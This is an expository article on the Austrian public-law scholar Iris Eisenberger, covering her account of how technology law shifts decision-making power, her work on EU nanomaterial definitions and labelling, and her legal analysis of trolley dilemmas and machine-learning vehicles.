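# Iris Eisenberger on the public-law regulation of AI and emerging technologies

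## Her career and her account of how law steers technology

Iris Eisenberger (born 1972 in Graz) is an Austrian legal scholar who studies how the state regulates new technologies. She is Professor of Innovation and Public Law at the University of Vienna. Her subjects have included nanomaterials, self-driving cars, blockchain and the European Union's AI Act. In much of this work she takes a constitutional lawyer's approach, asking who may decide about a new technology and within what limits.

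She studied law at Graz and then political theory at the London School of Economics, completing her master's degree in 2002. According to the curriculum vitae on the University of Vienna's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Iris Eisenberger, M.Sc. (LSE)* page, she also worked in the constitutional service of the Federal Chancellery, took a doctorate at Graz in 2004, and did research in Florence, at Harvard and in Freiburg before her habilitation at Vienna in 2014. She headed the law institute at BOKU, Vienna's University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences, from 2016 to 2020. She then held a chair in public and European business law at Graz until 2022, and has been in her present post since March 2022. Her Vienna inaugural lecture of June 2024, listed in Universität Wien's *Verzeichnis der Vorträge und der organisierten Veranstaltungen* (2025), was titled "Technologische Erosionen im Recht" (technological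 erosions in law).

In Austrian and German universities, the habilitation follows the doctorate. The candidate writes a second, larger thesis and, if the faculty accepts it, receives a licence to teach the subject independently, which is traditionally required for a professorship. Eisenberger's licence covers constitutional law, administrative law and the related parts of European law. Her thesis, *Innovation im Recht* ("Innovation in Law"), became a book of some 350 pages in 2016 and contains her general account of how law and technology interact.

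### The public-law background

Public law sets up, empowers and limits the state. Constitutional law distributes power among parliament, government and courts. Administrative law governs what authorities do from day to day, such as licensing a factory or taking a product off the market.

Austrian administrative law rests on the legality principle, in Article 18 of the Federal Constitution. An authority may act only on the basis of a statute, and parliament must write the statute precisely enough for citizens to foresee, and courts to check, what the authority may do. This is difficult with new technology, because parliament has to legislate with some precision about things that nobody has built yet. If it uses vague wording instead, the real decision falls to whoever gives that wording a specific meaning.

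Fundamental rights also limit parliament, and technology cases usually involve rights on both sides. Freedom of research and the freedom to run a business protect the inventor against bans, while privacy, equality and the right to life protect the people on whom the invention is used. In their classical form, these rights only forbid the state to do things. The duty to protect also requires the state to shield people from harm by others, such as companies. A parliament that ignores a dangerous product can therefore breach the constitution by inaction, though courts tend to give it considerable freedom to choose the remedy. Most of Eisenberger's questions concern the political choices that remain between doing too little and restricting too much.

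### Can law steer technology at all?

Eisenberger (2016) reports that Austrian legal writers have traditionally been sceptical about steering technological innovation, and she argues against this view in the book. Many of them hold that technology follows its own laws and that legislation cannot direct it. If they are right, lawyers can do little more than deal with the consequences of what engineers develop.

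She replies that legislatures have long made laws about technology, usually to achieve a particular aim. When they regulated the making of machines and tools, they wanted to rationalise production. Later they wanted to protect workers and neighbours, and later still to manage conflicts over nuclear power and genetic engineering.

This argument gives her only half of what she needs, because a parliament can intend to change the course of a technology without succeeding. She undertakes to show both that the typical provisions of technology law are deliberate and systematic and that they have a steering effect. She reserves the last part of the book for asking whether the means achieve their ends and what side effects they have. Her method is a lawyer's. She classifies provisions, asks what function they serve and places them in their administrative, constitutional and European context. This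 analysis can show what a provision allows and whom it empowers, but it is weaker evidence about what laboratories and companies would have done without the provision.

In the book, Eisenberger uses "steering" and "regulation" almost as synonyms for legal intervention in technological innovation. "Innovation law" is her name for the administrative law that governs the research, development, production and use of particular technologies. She studies how legislatures typically regulate technology, how these approaches spread, and where the constitution limits them, rather than which approach is best.

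### Seven aims

Eisenberger sorts this body of law by regulatory paradigm, meaning the overall aim that a piece of technology law pursues. She counts seven.

The rationalisation paradigm belongs to the early regulation of machines and tools, when legislatures wanted more orderly processes and products. Danger aversion, which protects life and health against hazards that people already understand, became prominent with industrial mass production. Risk precaution came with technologies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering, where the size of the danger is uncertain. In these cases the legislature tries to obtain the missing knowledge and weigh opposing interests, so that conflicts are prevented or at least kept orderly.

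The innovation promotion paradigm covers law meant to help create new products. Ethicisation responds to research at the borders between human, animal and machine, such as work on chimeras (organisms with cells from different species) or on enhancing human abilities. People are unsure which norms apply to such work, and legislation is supposed to give them some guidance. Under socio-economisation, lawmakers consider a technology's effects on society and the economy as well as its safety. Democratisation responds to large systems, such as the internet, in which the individual tends to disappear. The legislature tries to give individuals a say in how the technology develops.

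The book examines innovation promotion, ethicisation, socio-economisation and democratisation. Eisenberger leaves out rationalisation, danger aversion and risk precaution because legal scholars had already written so much about them. She cites Marburger's 1979 study of technical rules, Davy's 1990 book on averting danger from industrial plants and Di Fabio's 1994 book on risk decisions.

That is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a thesis, but legislatures usually pursue several aims at once, sometimes in a single statute. For example, Land Steiermark, the provincial government of Styria, lists five principles on which Austria's Gene Technology Act rests: precaution, the future, a step-by-step approach, democracy and ethics. Studying the democratic and ethical principles without the precautionary one shows only part of what parliament agreed to.

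### The techniques

A regulatory technique is a type of provision that legislatures repeatedly use to reach such an aim. Eisenberger matches each of her four paradigms with two or three techniques. In her chapter titles, she says fairly bluntly what legislatures hope to gain. The title of the chapter on ethics refers to "Angstabbau" (reducing fear), and that of the chapter on democracy to "Akzeptanzsteigerung" (raising acceptance).

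She analyses definitions, statutory objectives and what she calls "norms as an offer" as ways to promote innovation. A definition determines which products a set of rules covers, and so which companies must comply; her example is the EU's definitions of nanomaterials. A statutory objective is an opening provision that states a law's purpose and guides the authorities who apply it. For example, the first section of the Gene Technology Act sets two goals side by side, to protect health and the environment and to promote uses of genetic engineering that benefit people, according to the consolidated text in RIS, the Austrian government's legal database.

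"Norms as an offer" are technical standards and the related certification and accreditation, and they occur mostly in product law. A company may follow the standard, which makes it easier to show that its product is lawful, or prove this another way. However, under section 9 of the Standards Act 2016, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 9 NormG 2016 Verbindlicherklärung rein österreichischer Normen*, a statute or regulation can make a purely Austrian standard binding in whole or in part. If the federation does so, it must publish the content so that those affected can read it as they would read the law. The rule covers few standards, since those of purely Austrian origin make up under 10 per cent of the total, according to the explanatory notes to the Act, published by Parlament Österreich. European and international bodies produce most of the rest.

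The ethical techniques are bans and ethics clauses. A ban prohibits a line of research or a use, or denies it public funding, as the EU does when it refuses to fund research aimed at human reproductive cloning. An ethics clause is softer and makes a permit, grant or project depend on ethical acceptability without defining it. The ethical principle in the Gene Technology Act works similarly, and someone still has to decide what it requires in each case.

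Social-compatibility clauses and technology clauses fall under socio-economic aims. A social-compatibility clause lets the authorities weigh a product's effects on society. The Gene Technology Act's clause on "social incompatibility" is directed at genetically modified products that would place an unjustified burden on society or on groups within it. Technology clauses tie a legal duty to a level of technical development, typically the "state of the art". Austria's Trade Code, for example, requires plant operators to limit air pollution according to the state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as engineering improves, without parliament having to amend the law. Lawyers know technology clauses mainly from danger aversion, the field that Eisenberger sets aside, which suggests that different paradigms share techniques more than the scheme implies.

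Democratisation includes labelling duties and the "democracy principle". Labels leave part of the judgement to the buyer. EU law requires them for nanomaterials in cosmetics, food and biocides, and Eisenberger, Greßler and Nentwich, in *Zur freiwilligen und verpflichtenden Nano-Kennzeichnung von verbrauchernahen Produkten*, describe these duties as drawing consumers into the management of risk. The democracy principle in the Gene Technology Act requires the authorities to inform the public and let it take part, as far as the Act provides. It is unusual as a working rule for the administration, because democracy normally belongs in a constitution. The Gentechnikkommission, the expert commission under the Act, reports to parliament on each of the five principles. Participation of this kind does not necessarily change any decision.

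### Who gains the power to decide

Eisenberger's central claim is that these techniques shift the power to decide, and with it the authority to say what the law means. Each technique leaves questions for someone other than parliament to settle. Standards bodies, often private ones, settle them when a law relies on standards, ethics committees when it contains an ethics clause, and engineers when it refers to the state of the art.

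She does not object to every such shift. Constitutional and EU law give the legislature wide political discretion, and she concedes that a lawful choice may be irrational in its motives or may work badly. She asks when the legislature exceeds that discretion. She is especially interested in cases where politicians justify regulating a technology, or leaving it alone, with arguments drawn from the technology itself, such as "nobody can stop this development" or "the system only works this way". Politicians who argue this way present a choice between competing interests as a technical fact. A parliament that accepts such arguments fails to weigh those interests, which fundamental rights require it to do.

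Her shorter texts state the positive side of this view more plainly. In BOKU's *Mit Juristen reden lernen*, a 2017 interview, she says one task of legal scholarship is to develop instruments that let society help decide where technical systems go. She adds that lawyers should start early because developments are hard to reverse once they exist. In *Digitalisierung und Selbstbestimmung*, an article about blockchain, Eisenberger (2017) argues that far-reaching value decisions belong in broad public debate and finally with the elected legislature. For the general point, she cites her book's discussion of technical standards. Her later worry about programmers setting rules through code thus grew out of an earlier worry about private bodies setting rules through standards.

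### A worked case: predicting bank robberies

The book opens with three products: Paro, a robot seal for people with dementia; RoboRoach, a live cockroach that its owner steers by smartphone; and BankVis, image-processing software that is supposed to recognise a bank robbery before it happens. BankVis analyses the people in a bank's lobby automatically and in real time, using body language, suspicious movement patterns and particular physical features as indicators. Eisenberger uses the example to ask who may decide whether such a product is desirable, within what limits, and under what substantive, organisational and procedural rules.

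If no statute covers the case, the bank decides whether to run the software. A private company may do what the law does not forbid, so the main obstacle is general data protection law. The vendor makes what is perhaps the more important decision, which movements count as suspicious. If the police wanted to run the software, the legality principle would apply in full, and Parliament would have to authorise it in a statute that made clear what the police may record and when they may act on it. The term "suspicious movement" is poorly suited to such a statute, since nobody entering a bank could know which movements to avoid.

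The rulings that Eisenberger collects in her 2017 article help show where the limits lie. In 2007 the Austrian Constitutional Court accepted automatic speed measurement over a stretch of road, but only for enforcing traffic rules and not across the whole road network. The operators had to announce the system on the spot and design it to delete unlawfully retained data without delay. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was stricter about dragnet searches, in which the police compare masses of personal data to find people with certain traits. It allowed them only once there is a concrete danger to high-ranking interests. Police use of BankVis would be hard to reconcile with either decision. The speed system also registers everyone, since it has to time each vehicle at both ends of the stretch, but it then checks them against a fixed limit that drivers can know in advance. BankVis has no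 such limit and scans everyone who walks in for signs of a crime that nobody has yet committed. The German ruling does not bind Austria, but it prohibits almost exactly this kind of search.

A bank, however, is a private user, and Eisenberger notes in the article that the main threat now comes from private users of such technology. Under the state's duty to protect, customers can claim protection against being profiled by their bank, and cashiers can claim protection against armed robbers. The legislature has to balance these claims. It could ban the software, require a permit, or allow it on condition that a person checks each alarm before anyone calls the police and that anyone wrongly flagged can complain to an authority.

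The choice of regulatory technique then determines who decides. If the statute requires the "state of the art", engineers decide how many false alarms are tolerable; if it requires ethical acceptability, a committee does. If it requires a sign at the door, the decision passes to the customers, who cannot easily refuse because they need a bank account. If parliament does nothing because the software is already on the market, the vendor decides through the software's settings.

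### Hoffmann-Riem, and the missing critics

The best-known work on law and innovation in German is by Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a public lawyer and former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. He defines the subject much more widely. In their introduction to *Innovationsverantwortung* (Eifert and Hoffmann-Riem 2009), he and Saskia Fritzsche count as an innovation anything that the affected part of society regards as one, including social innovations. Their key term is "innovation responsibility", by which they mean the concern of both the state and private innovators that innovations should be compatible with the common good. In the almost 900 pages of *Innovation und Recht*, Hoffmann-Riem (2016) examines how law influences innovations and what place innovation has within law itself, with examples from genetic engineering to the health system.

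Hoffmann-Riem's view of whether law can steer technology falls somewhere between Eisenberger's and that of the sceptics she attacks. He and Fritzsche agree that innovation runs in loops and jumps that are hard to foresee, so fixed commands and bans capture it poorly. They conclude that lawyers need other instruments, including liability law, and that public and private law should work together. Eisenberger stays inside administrative law and works with its existing instruments, including bans. She also says that the general theory of steering through law, to which Hoffmann-Riem contributed a good deal, is outside her subject. She adds attention to power by starting from who has obtained the authority to define the common good, whereas Hoffmann-Riem starts from what law should achieve for it.

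Published reviews of *Innovation im Recht* are hard to find, so there is little visible evidence that other scholars have tested its claims. Her own footnotes cite one opponent, Christian Piska, who favours restraint in regulating blockchain where she wants the legislature to decide. A critic could also question what she counts as a loss of power. Parliament enacted the ethics clause and the reference to standards, and it can repeal them. On that view, delegation is one way of governing, and a sensible one in fields such as chemistry, where experts know more than parliament does. The answer has to be that repeal is sometimes only a theoretical option, because the standard comes from a European body or because industry has already built around it. Finding out how often that is true would take empirical research, because a classification of legal provisions cannot show it.

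## Nanotechnology, precaution and regulation under uncertainty

Between 2010 and 2019 Eisenberger wrote repeatedly about nanotechnology, often with researchers from the Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences. Nanomaterials consist of particles or structures measuring roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Manufacturers use them in sunscreens, food, textiles and disinfectants.

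Nanoparticles are both useful and a cause for concern because of their size. Smaller particles have more surface area for their weight, so they react more readily with their surroundings. A gram of 50 nm spheres has 20 times the surface area of a gram of 1,000 nm spheres of the same material. Very small particles can also reach organs that larger ones cannot, and insoluble ones may accumulate in the body. Whether they do harm there depends on the material, and toxicologists had little data when the EU began to discuss regulation in the 2000s.

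### Why existing law fitted badly

Existing law on chemicals, workplaces and consumer products already applied to nanomaterials, but most of it regulated substances with little regard to particle size. In an overview for the Institute of Technology Assessment (2010), Eisenberger and four co-authors use REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to show the difficulty. A manufacturer must register a substance once it makes more than one tonne a year, and must add a chemical safety report above ten tonnes. A company that makes 900 kilograms a year of a substance, all of it in nano form, therefore doesn't have to register it, and at nine tonnes it must register the substance but doesn't need a safety report. REACH also originally exempted graphite from registration altogether, but the EU removed the exemption because of graphite's properties in nano form.

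In 2008 the European Commission considered existing law sufficient for nanomaterials. The European Parliament disagreed in April 2009 and demanded new rules under the slogan "no data, no market", meaning that nobody should sell a material without safety data. By that autumn the Commission had accepted that the rules on chemicals, food and cosmetics had to change. Ruggiu (2015), in *The consolidation process of the EU regulatory framework on nanotechnologies*, also dates the collapse of the two institutions' earlier agreement on a flexible, experimental approach to 2009. The EU amended REACH's annexes in 2018 to cover nano forms explicitly, but left the one-tonne threshold in place.

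### What counts as a nanomaterial

Special rules for nanomaterials need a definition, and the EU soon had several. In a study of labelling for the Institute of Technology Assessment (2012), Eisenberger, Sabine Greßler and Michael Nentwich compare three of them:

| EU law | Size | Only if made on purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | 1 to 100 nm, and the material must be insoluble or persist in the body | Yes |
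| Food labelling | Up to about 100 nm, or larger if the material keeps properties typical of the nanoscale | Yes |
| Biocides (such as disinfectants) | 1 to 100 nm for at least half of the particles, by number | No |

A natural mineral powder could thus be a nanomaterial in a disinfectant but not in a face cream. In 2012 the three authors were fairly relaxed about this, since they thought different uses might justify or even require different definitions. They also noted that the legislature had given the Commission only part of the power to define the term, apparently because it saw the question as political as well as technical.

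By 2019 Eisenberger was more critical. In *Nature Nanotechnology*, she and Miernicki analysed the legal wording of the definitions, while Hofmann, von der Kammer and Praetorius assessed whether a laboratory could apply them. The lawyers found definitions without thresholds and terms without a usable meaning, such as "insoluble" and "characteristic properties". Most materials dissolve to some extent, so a manufacturer needs to know how much must dissolve, in what liquid and how quickly. The scientists found unsolved measurement problems. All five concluded that classifying a material as EU law requires was nearly impossible in practice, so the rules might fail to protect health and the environment while leaving innovative companies unsure of their duties.

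This criticism is stronger than the usual complaint about vague drafting, because if the statute does not specify the test, whether a company has to label its product may depend on the measuring method. Laboratories and authorities then choose that method, although the legislature had wanted to decide the political part of the question itself.

In 2011 the Commission had recommended a common definition, which the biocides law largely adopted. It covered natural, incidental and manufactured materials in which at least 50 per cent of the particles, by number, measured 1 to 100 nm in one or more dimensions. Particles inside clumps counted too. In special cases regulators could lower the threshold to anything between 1 and 50 per cent.

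Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. Suppose a powder consists of 100 equally dense spheres, 60 of them 50 nm across and 40 of them 1,000 nm across. By number, 60 per cent of the particles are nano-sized, which is above the 50 per cent threshold, so the powder is a nanomaterial. But a sphere's mass grows with the cube of its diameter, so each large sphere weighs as much as 8,000 small ones, and the small spheres make up only about 0.02 per cent of the mass. With these two sizes, a powder reaches the 50 per cent threshold when the small spheres make up about 0.0125 per cent of its mass. A threshold based on mass would exclude almost any powder that contained some coarse grains, which is a good reason to count. However, counting requires laboratories to reliably find and measure particles that contribute almost nothing to the weight.

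The Commission revised its recommendation in 2022. As CHEManager (2023) reports, a nanomaterial must now consist of solid particles, and the definition expressly includes elongated and plate-like ones. The 50 per cent threshold remains, but the option of lowering it has been removed. This makes the definition more predictable, though companies may have to reclassify materials they have sold for years. The counting problem remains, and a recommendation cannot by itself change the definitions in binding laws.

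### Labels

Most of the 2012 study for the Institute of Technology Assessment is about labels, beginning with voluntary ones. A group of medium-sized German companies introduced a quality seal in January 2008. By 2012 only two products had received it, and one was no longer on sale. The British Standards Institution published labelling guidance in 2007, but industry did not take it up. Friends of the Earth in Australia published a list for consumers of sunscreens that were free of manufactured nanoparticles according to their makers. It withdrew the list after tests found nanomaterials in some of them.

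Eisenberger and her co-authors attribute the failure of voluntary labels to opposition from industry and probably to weak consumer demand. Surveys suggest stronger demand. Condon (2020), in *Nanomaterials labelling has to improve to gain public's trust*, reports a study for the European Chemicals Agency in which nearly 90 per cent of respondents wanted clearer labelling. But the study covered only five countries, and people may tell a pollster they want labels without looking for them when they shop.

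The EU required labels for nanomaterials in cosmetics from July 2013 and in food from December 2014. Manufacturers must put the word "nano" in brackets after the ingredient. Only biocide labels must also mention specific risks. The European Parliament's environment committee also wanted labels on electrical equipment but gave way to massive opposition. A plan for novel foods failed in 2011.

The label "titanium dioxide (nano)" on a sunscreen indicates the size of the particles, not their safety. According to Analytik News, experts at the Commission's Joint Research Centre stress that the label is independent of risk. Industry associations feared that consumers would still take it as a warning. Eisenberger, Greßler and Nentwich share some of this concern. EU labelling originally concerned products that were evidently risky. If legislators now require labels for a few product groups regardless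 of risk, they treat similar materials unequally and make the regulation of risk harder to follow. The argument is persuasive for labels meant as safety information, but weaker for labels meant to let people choose for other reasons, as they do when they buy organic food.

### The code of conduct for research

The EU's first legal measure specifically for nanotechnology was the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 7 February 2008 on a code of conduct* (2008), a non-binding text of the kind lawyers call soft law. It asked governments, funding bodies and researchers to follow seven principles: public well-being, sustainability, precaution, democracy, excellence, innovation and responsibility. Eisenberger's *EU-Verhaltenskodex Nanotechnologie* (2012) examined the code from the standpoint of the rule of law and democracy. She and Nentwich condensed the paper into a shorter text,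 which Nanowerk published in English as *The EU code of conduct for nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2013).

Their main objection is that the code is unclear. It gives priority to research that is useful to the general public without defining usefulness. It discourages funding for research that might violate "fundamental ethical principles", but does not name these principles. Even the meaning of "accountability" is uncertain, since the German version could impose a legal duty while the English one suggests a culture of responsibility.

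Vague wording in soft law does more damage when the text becomes binding indirectly, as has happened in the Netherlands. The national research funder there must write the Commission's code into its contracts for nano research, so scientists who accept a grant are legally bound by principles drafted as advice. The Commission had consulted the public for three months, but no parliament had to vote on the text, so the problem is one of democracy as well as drafting. Austria took no comparable steps. If it did, the code would raise a problem under the constitutional freedom of science. The Austrian Constitutional Court allows general laws, such as criminal law, to limit research, but not restrictions deliberately aimed at narrowing that freedom. Eisenberger and Nentwich do not rule out bans or ethical controls, but these would have to meet the constitutional test.

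They also give the case for soft law. The EU had few powers over research, and Vöneky and von Achenbach (2008), in *Erste Stellungnahme zu der „Empfehlung der Kommission für einen Verhaltenskodex*, doubted whether these were enough for a code with such strong practical effects. The reply is that recommendations exist to let the Commission give a political impulse where it cannot harmonise national law, and that practical influence is part of their purpose. A note in the German original, published by the Institut für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung (2012), cites Eisenberger's 2010 working paper for this reply. She therefore defends the Commission's right to issue the code while criticising much of its content.

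The code had little influence. Member states blocked a planned revision and ignored the request for annual reports. The Commission nevertheless considered extending the code's principles to all emerging technologies, and to production and use as well as research. Eisenberger and Nentwich thought such a generally worded text was unlikely to become a workable standard.

Eisenberger returned to research freedom in 2019, in a chapter with F. Bereuter on fundamental rights and "dual-use" research, which can serve both civilian and military ends. Her *Verzeichnis der Publikationen* lists the chapter as part of *Nanotechnology: Regulation and Public Discourse*, a volume she edited with A. Kallhoff and C. Schwarz-Plaschg.

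### Three countries and the EU

How far a government relies on soft law also depends on its habits. *Cultures and Strategies in the Regulation of Nanotechnology in Germany, Austria, Switzerland* (Kurath, Nentwich and colleagues, 2014; Eisenberger is the fourth author) compares the three countries and the EU between 2000 and 2013. The researchers analysed laws and other documents, conducted interviews and attended the relevant meetings to find out what people discussed, who took part and which instruments they used.

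The debate began with broad questions, including human enhancement and fair distribution, and later narrowed to the safety of particular materials as more groups joined. Germany, Austria and Switzerland passed no binding nano-specific statutes in this period. In Germany, manufacturers and authorities wrote guidelines together, and a national commission brought together industry, scientists and environmental groups. Austria started later and relied on cooperation led by public authorities. In Switzerland, insurers, consultants and think tanks acted first, and the authorities followed with their own voluntary tools. Only the EU used binding law, which it applied product by product.

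The authors were surprised that regulation in Germany and Austria was so similar. In their account, the Austrian constitution permits research unless a law forbids it, while the German one requires state authorisation for hazardous technologies. They infer that constitutions influenced everyday regulation less than one would expect, perhaps because EU law and the groups involved mattered more.

They also warn that self-regulation gives private groups more influence. Companies and associations have their own aims, such as securing a market or avoiding a statute, and these can distract from protecting health and the environment. In Germany, they say, manufacturers influenced the environment ministry's decision not to set up a voluntary reporting scheme like those in Britain and the United States. Because the study covers only selected measures, it is better evidence that this can happen than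 of how often it does. Nentwich's institute also took part in the Austrian debate that he helped to analyse.

### Her view of precaution

The precautionary principle allows the state to act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established whether it will occur. Eisenberger's publication list, which runs to the end of 2019, contains no general treatise on the principle, and her 2016 book does not cover risk precaution. Her view has to be inferred from remarks in the nanotechnology papers.

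In *Nano-Regulierung in Österreich (II)*, a study of Austrian law, Eisenberger, Nentwich and colleagues (2010) expect that gaps in knowledge about nanotechnology and its rapid, partly unforeseeable development will force specific corrections to existing law, and occasionally a new direction. They want the corrected law to manage both risk and innovation. Their argument supports adjusting the law step by step, but it doesn't imply a moratorium or waiting for proof of harm.

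The code of conduct contained a much stricter version. Researchers were to keep nano-objects out of the human body, food and other consumer products until studies of long-term safety existed. Yet the Cosmetics Regulation of 2009 let companies sell products containing nanomaterials, subject to a safety assessment and, later, a label. The EU was thus more cautious in its advice to researchers than in its binding law for sellers. Eisenberger and Nentwich describe the precaution principle in the code without attacking it. They object to unclear duties and to possible interference with the freedom of science. Eisenberger seems to accept precaution as a reason to legislate if the resulting rules are clear and respect fundamental rights.

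Her 2019 comment on genome editing, the targeted alteration of an organism's DNA, concerns a ruling in which precaution played a large part. In case C-528/16, decided in July 2018, the EU Court of Justice held that plants altered with newer editing techniques fall under the full rules for genetically modified organisms. Older methods with a long safety record, such as irradiating seeds to cause random mutations, stay exempt. Two plants with the same mutation can therefore face different rules if breeders produced them differently. Eisenberger's title refers to the effects of a European "Vogel-Strauß-Politik", a policy of burying one's head in the sand. The phrase is plainly critical, but the title alone does not show whether she was criticising the Court or the legislature, or which rule she would prefer.

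The 2018 ruling still governs edited plants. In December 2025 negotiators for Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a regulation that would free many edited plants, those whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, from the rules for genetically modified organisms. The regulation would apply two years after it enters into force. Seed for these plants would carry a label, but food made from them would not.

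## Self-driving vehicles, algorithms and fundamental rights

With nanomaterials, laboratories and authorities came to settle questions that the legislature had wanted to decide itself. Self-driving cars could similarly let carmakers decide a graver question, namely who dies when an accident is unavoidable. *Autonomes Fahren und Recht* (Eisenberger, Lachmayer and Eisenberger 2017) collects papers from a conference that its three editors held at BOKU in May 2016. It was the first detailed legal study of automated driving in Austria. Iris Eisenberger wrote its chapter on the trolley problem and, with the traffic engineer Christian Gruber, another on vehicles that learn.

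### The trolley problem

In the standard version of the trolley problem, a runaway tram is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. People who judge actions only by their results would throw the switch. Others object that the bystander would be killing someone, whereas doing nothing only lets people die. The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot started the debate in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later took it up.

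Lawyers considered such cases before self-driving cars existed. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, cites the German jurist Josef Kohler, who in 1915 imagined a driver who cannot stop in time and can only choose whom to hit. Kohler asked whether a court could punish this driver afterwards. With self-driving cars, someone has to decide beforehand. A human driver reacts in a fraction of a second, while a manufacturer can deliberate and then apply its decision to every car it sells.

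Some critics consider trolley cases too far-fetched to guide regulation. Kirchmair replies that millions of cars will eventually meet even very unlikely situations. Engineers also face a more ordinary form of the question when they decide how much risk of a collision a manoeuvre may create. For example, a car that moves left to give a cyclist more room comes closer to oncoming traffic.

### Which rules would be lawful?

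Eisenberger's chapter compares strategies based on the people involved, the outcome, or the process of deciding. *Einleitung*, the book's introduction by Eisenberger, Lachmayer and Eisenberger, summarises her argument. To see how the strategies differ, suppose a car's brakes fail and it can avoid three pedestrians crossing ahead against a red light only by swerving into a cyclist who is obeying the rules.

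| Criterion | What the car does | Her assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (fewest deaths) | Hits the cyclist | Unlawful, because it weighs human lives against each other |
| Personal traits, such as status or wealth | Hits whoever ranks lower | Regularly violates the principle of equality |
| Conduct (who obeyed the rules) | Hits the pedestrians | Could be lawful in certain conflicts |
| Chance | Chooses at random | Could be lawful in certain conflicts |

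Eisenberger tests the strategies against what fundamental rights require and forbid. The state would breach its duty to protect if it let algorithms that can decide over life and death onto the market without a legal framework. The prohibitions limit what that framework may contain, so her conclusion applies to parliament as well as carmakers. Parliament could not order cars to save the greatest number, even if most voters wanted this.

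Kirchmair cites the chapter when he argues that manufacturers and private individuals must not make these decisions themselves. In his view, private people may choose between life and death only in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. He objects to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety ahead of pedestrians'.

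Konrad Lachmayer, a constitutional lawyer and co-editor of the 2017 book, adds that it is a problem for democracy if private companies alone write driving software, because the software directs people's behaviour. Eisenberger and colleagues report that he suggests borrowing review procedures from environmental impact assessment to give the public some influence.

Eisenberger leaves open two criteria, conduct and chance, and both have difficulties. If the car chooses by conduct, a child who runs into the road after a ball counts as a rule-breaker, and death is an absurd penalty for that. The car would also have to work out almost instantly who was at fault. Choosing at random avoids both problems but leads to more deaths.

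### The case for saving the most lives

Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five. If it chooses at random, with equal odds, three people die on average. If it always spares the larger group, one person dies. If none of the six knows beforehand which position they will be in, each faces a one-in-two risk of death under the random rule and a one-in-six risk under the other. Before the accident, all six therefore have a reason to prefer the rule that spares the larger group.

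Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, discusses a program for self-driving cars that would weigh potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries. He examines whether it would treat victims as mere instruments, put certain groups at greater risk and create bad incentives. For instance, a car that minimised severity would hit a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

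Kirchmair argues from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take measures to save lives. He thinks this gives the principle of minimising harm a prominent place, potentially even where it means offsetting lives against each other. A state that ignores the technical possibility of saving more people also lets people die, and must justify that too. Kirchmair considers these cases fundamentally different from that of a hijacked airliner that the air force could shoot down to save people on the ground, a comparison lawyers often make.

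So he and Eisenberger both start from the duty to protect but arrive at different limits. They disagree over whether making a general rule before anyone knows who the victims will be counts as the forbidden weighing of lives. According to the introduction, outcome-based algorithms necessarily weigh lives in this way, which leaves no exception for rules made in advance. The calculation above gives reason to question that position, because the rule would lower the risk for everyone in the example.

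Real risks are less evenly spread, which lends her position some support. A car that always spares the larger group shifts danger onto people who usually travel alone, such as cyclists, and not all of them would agree to this beforehand. But this is an argument about fairness between groups, and a legislature could partly address it by adjusting the rule. Justifying a complete ban requires the stronger premise that the state may never sacrifice one life to save several.

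Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which Kirchmair describes as the first comprehensive law of its kind, requires a system for preventing accidents. He thinks it falls short as a model for other countries because German lawmakers were reluctant to regulate the dilemmas fully.

### Vehicles that learn

All the criteria in the table depend on somebody writing a rule into the car, but Gruber and Eisenberger describe a technology in which nobody has to write one.

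In conventional software, programmers use a decision tree to specify how the car reacts to each event. The same input always produces the same reaction, and an inspector can trace why. Traffic law leaves the programmers some choice. Gruber and Eisenberger cite Austrian Supreme Court rulings that 27 to 32 centimetres is too close when passing another vehicle at 50 km/h, while 40 centimetres is enough at 5 km/h. Programmers must then choose a distance for 30 km/h, and the choice may depend on whether the manufacturer prefers a sporty or a cautious style. Every refinement, such as taking a bend differently in the rain, adds branches to the tree, and longer programs contain more errors. Gruber and Eisenberger expect this method to fail in the long run.

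Deep learning replaces the tree with an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of connected units whose settings a computer adjusts during training. Engineers record sensor data while people drive, along with how they steer, brake and accelerate, and the network learns to react similarly. Engineers can label the examples as good or bad driving (supervised learning) or let the network find patterns in unlabelled data (unsupervised learning). They can also reward it for good runs, real or simulated, and let it try again (reinforcement learning).

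The manufacturer still sets the goals, but the values now come from the data. The car therefore drives much like the average of the drivers who trained it, and it may copy their offences as well as their skill. Some of those offences are useful, such as briefly crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room or to get round a badly parked car. Gruber and Eisenberger note that a car that drives this way is easier for other people to predict and keeps the traffic moving.

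They suggest writing the safety rules in conventional code that can overrule the network, for instance when the car exceeds the speed limit. This is sensible engineering, but someone must then decide which traffic rules a car has to obey and which it may bend, a distinction the legislature has never made for human drivers.

Approval is also harder, because inspectors can read the code of a trained network but can't follow how it arrives at a reaction. They can only compare what the car does in a test with what it should do. Gruber and Eisenberger consider a kind of driving licence for cars. A public authority would admit a car after it had completed a set number of kilometres or test scenarios without an accident, and would re-examine it regularly. In principle, each software update would require repeating the full test. They concede that the tests could cover only part of what happens in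 real traffic.

Suppose, as a rough figure, that human drivers cause one death per 100 million kilometres. A car that was exactly as dangerous would still have about a 5 per cent chance of driving 300 million kilometres without killing anyone. A test based on deaths alone would therefore have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car was no more dangerous than human drivers. The test would have to start again after each update. Human learners can take a much shorter test because they bring experience from the rest of their lives, which, as the two authors point out, is hard to teach a car.

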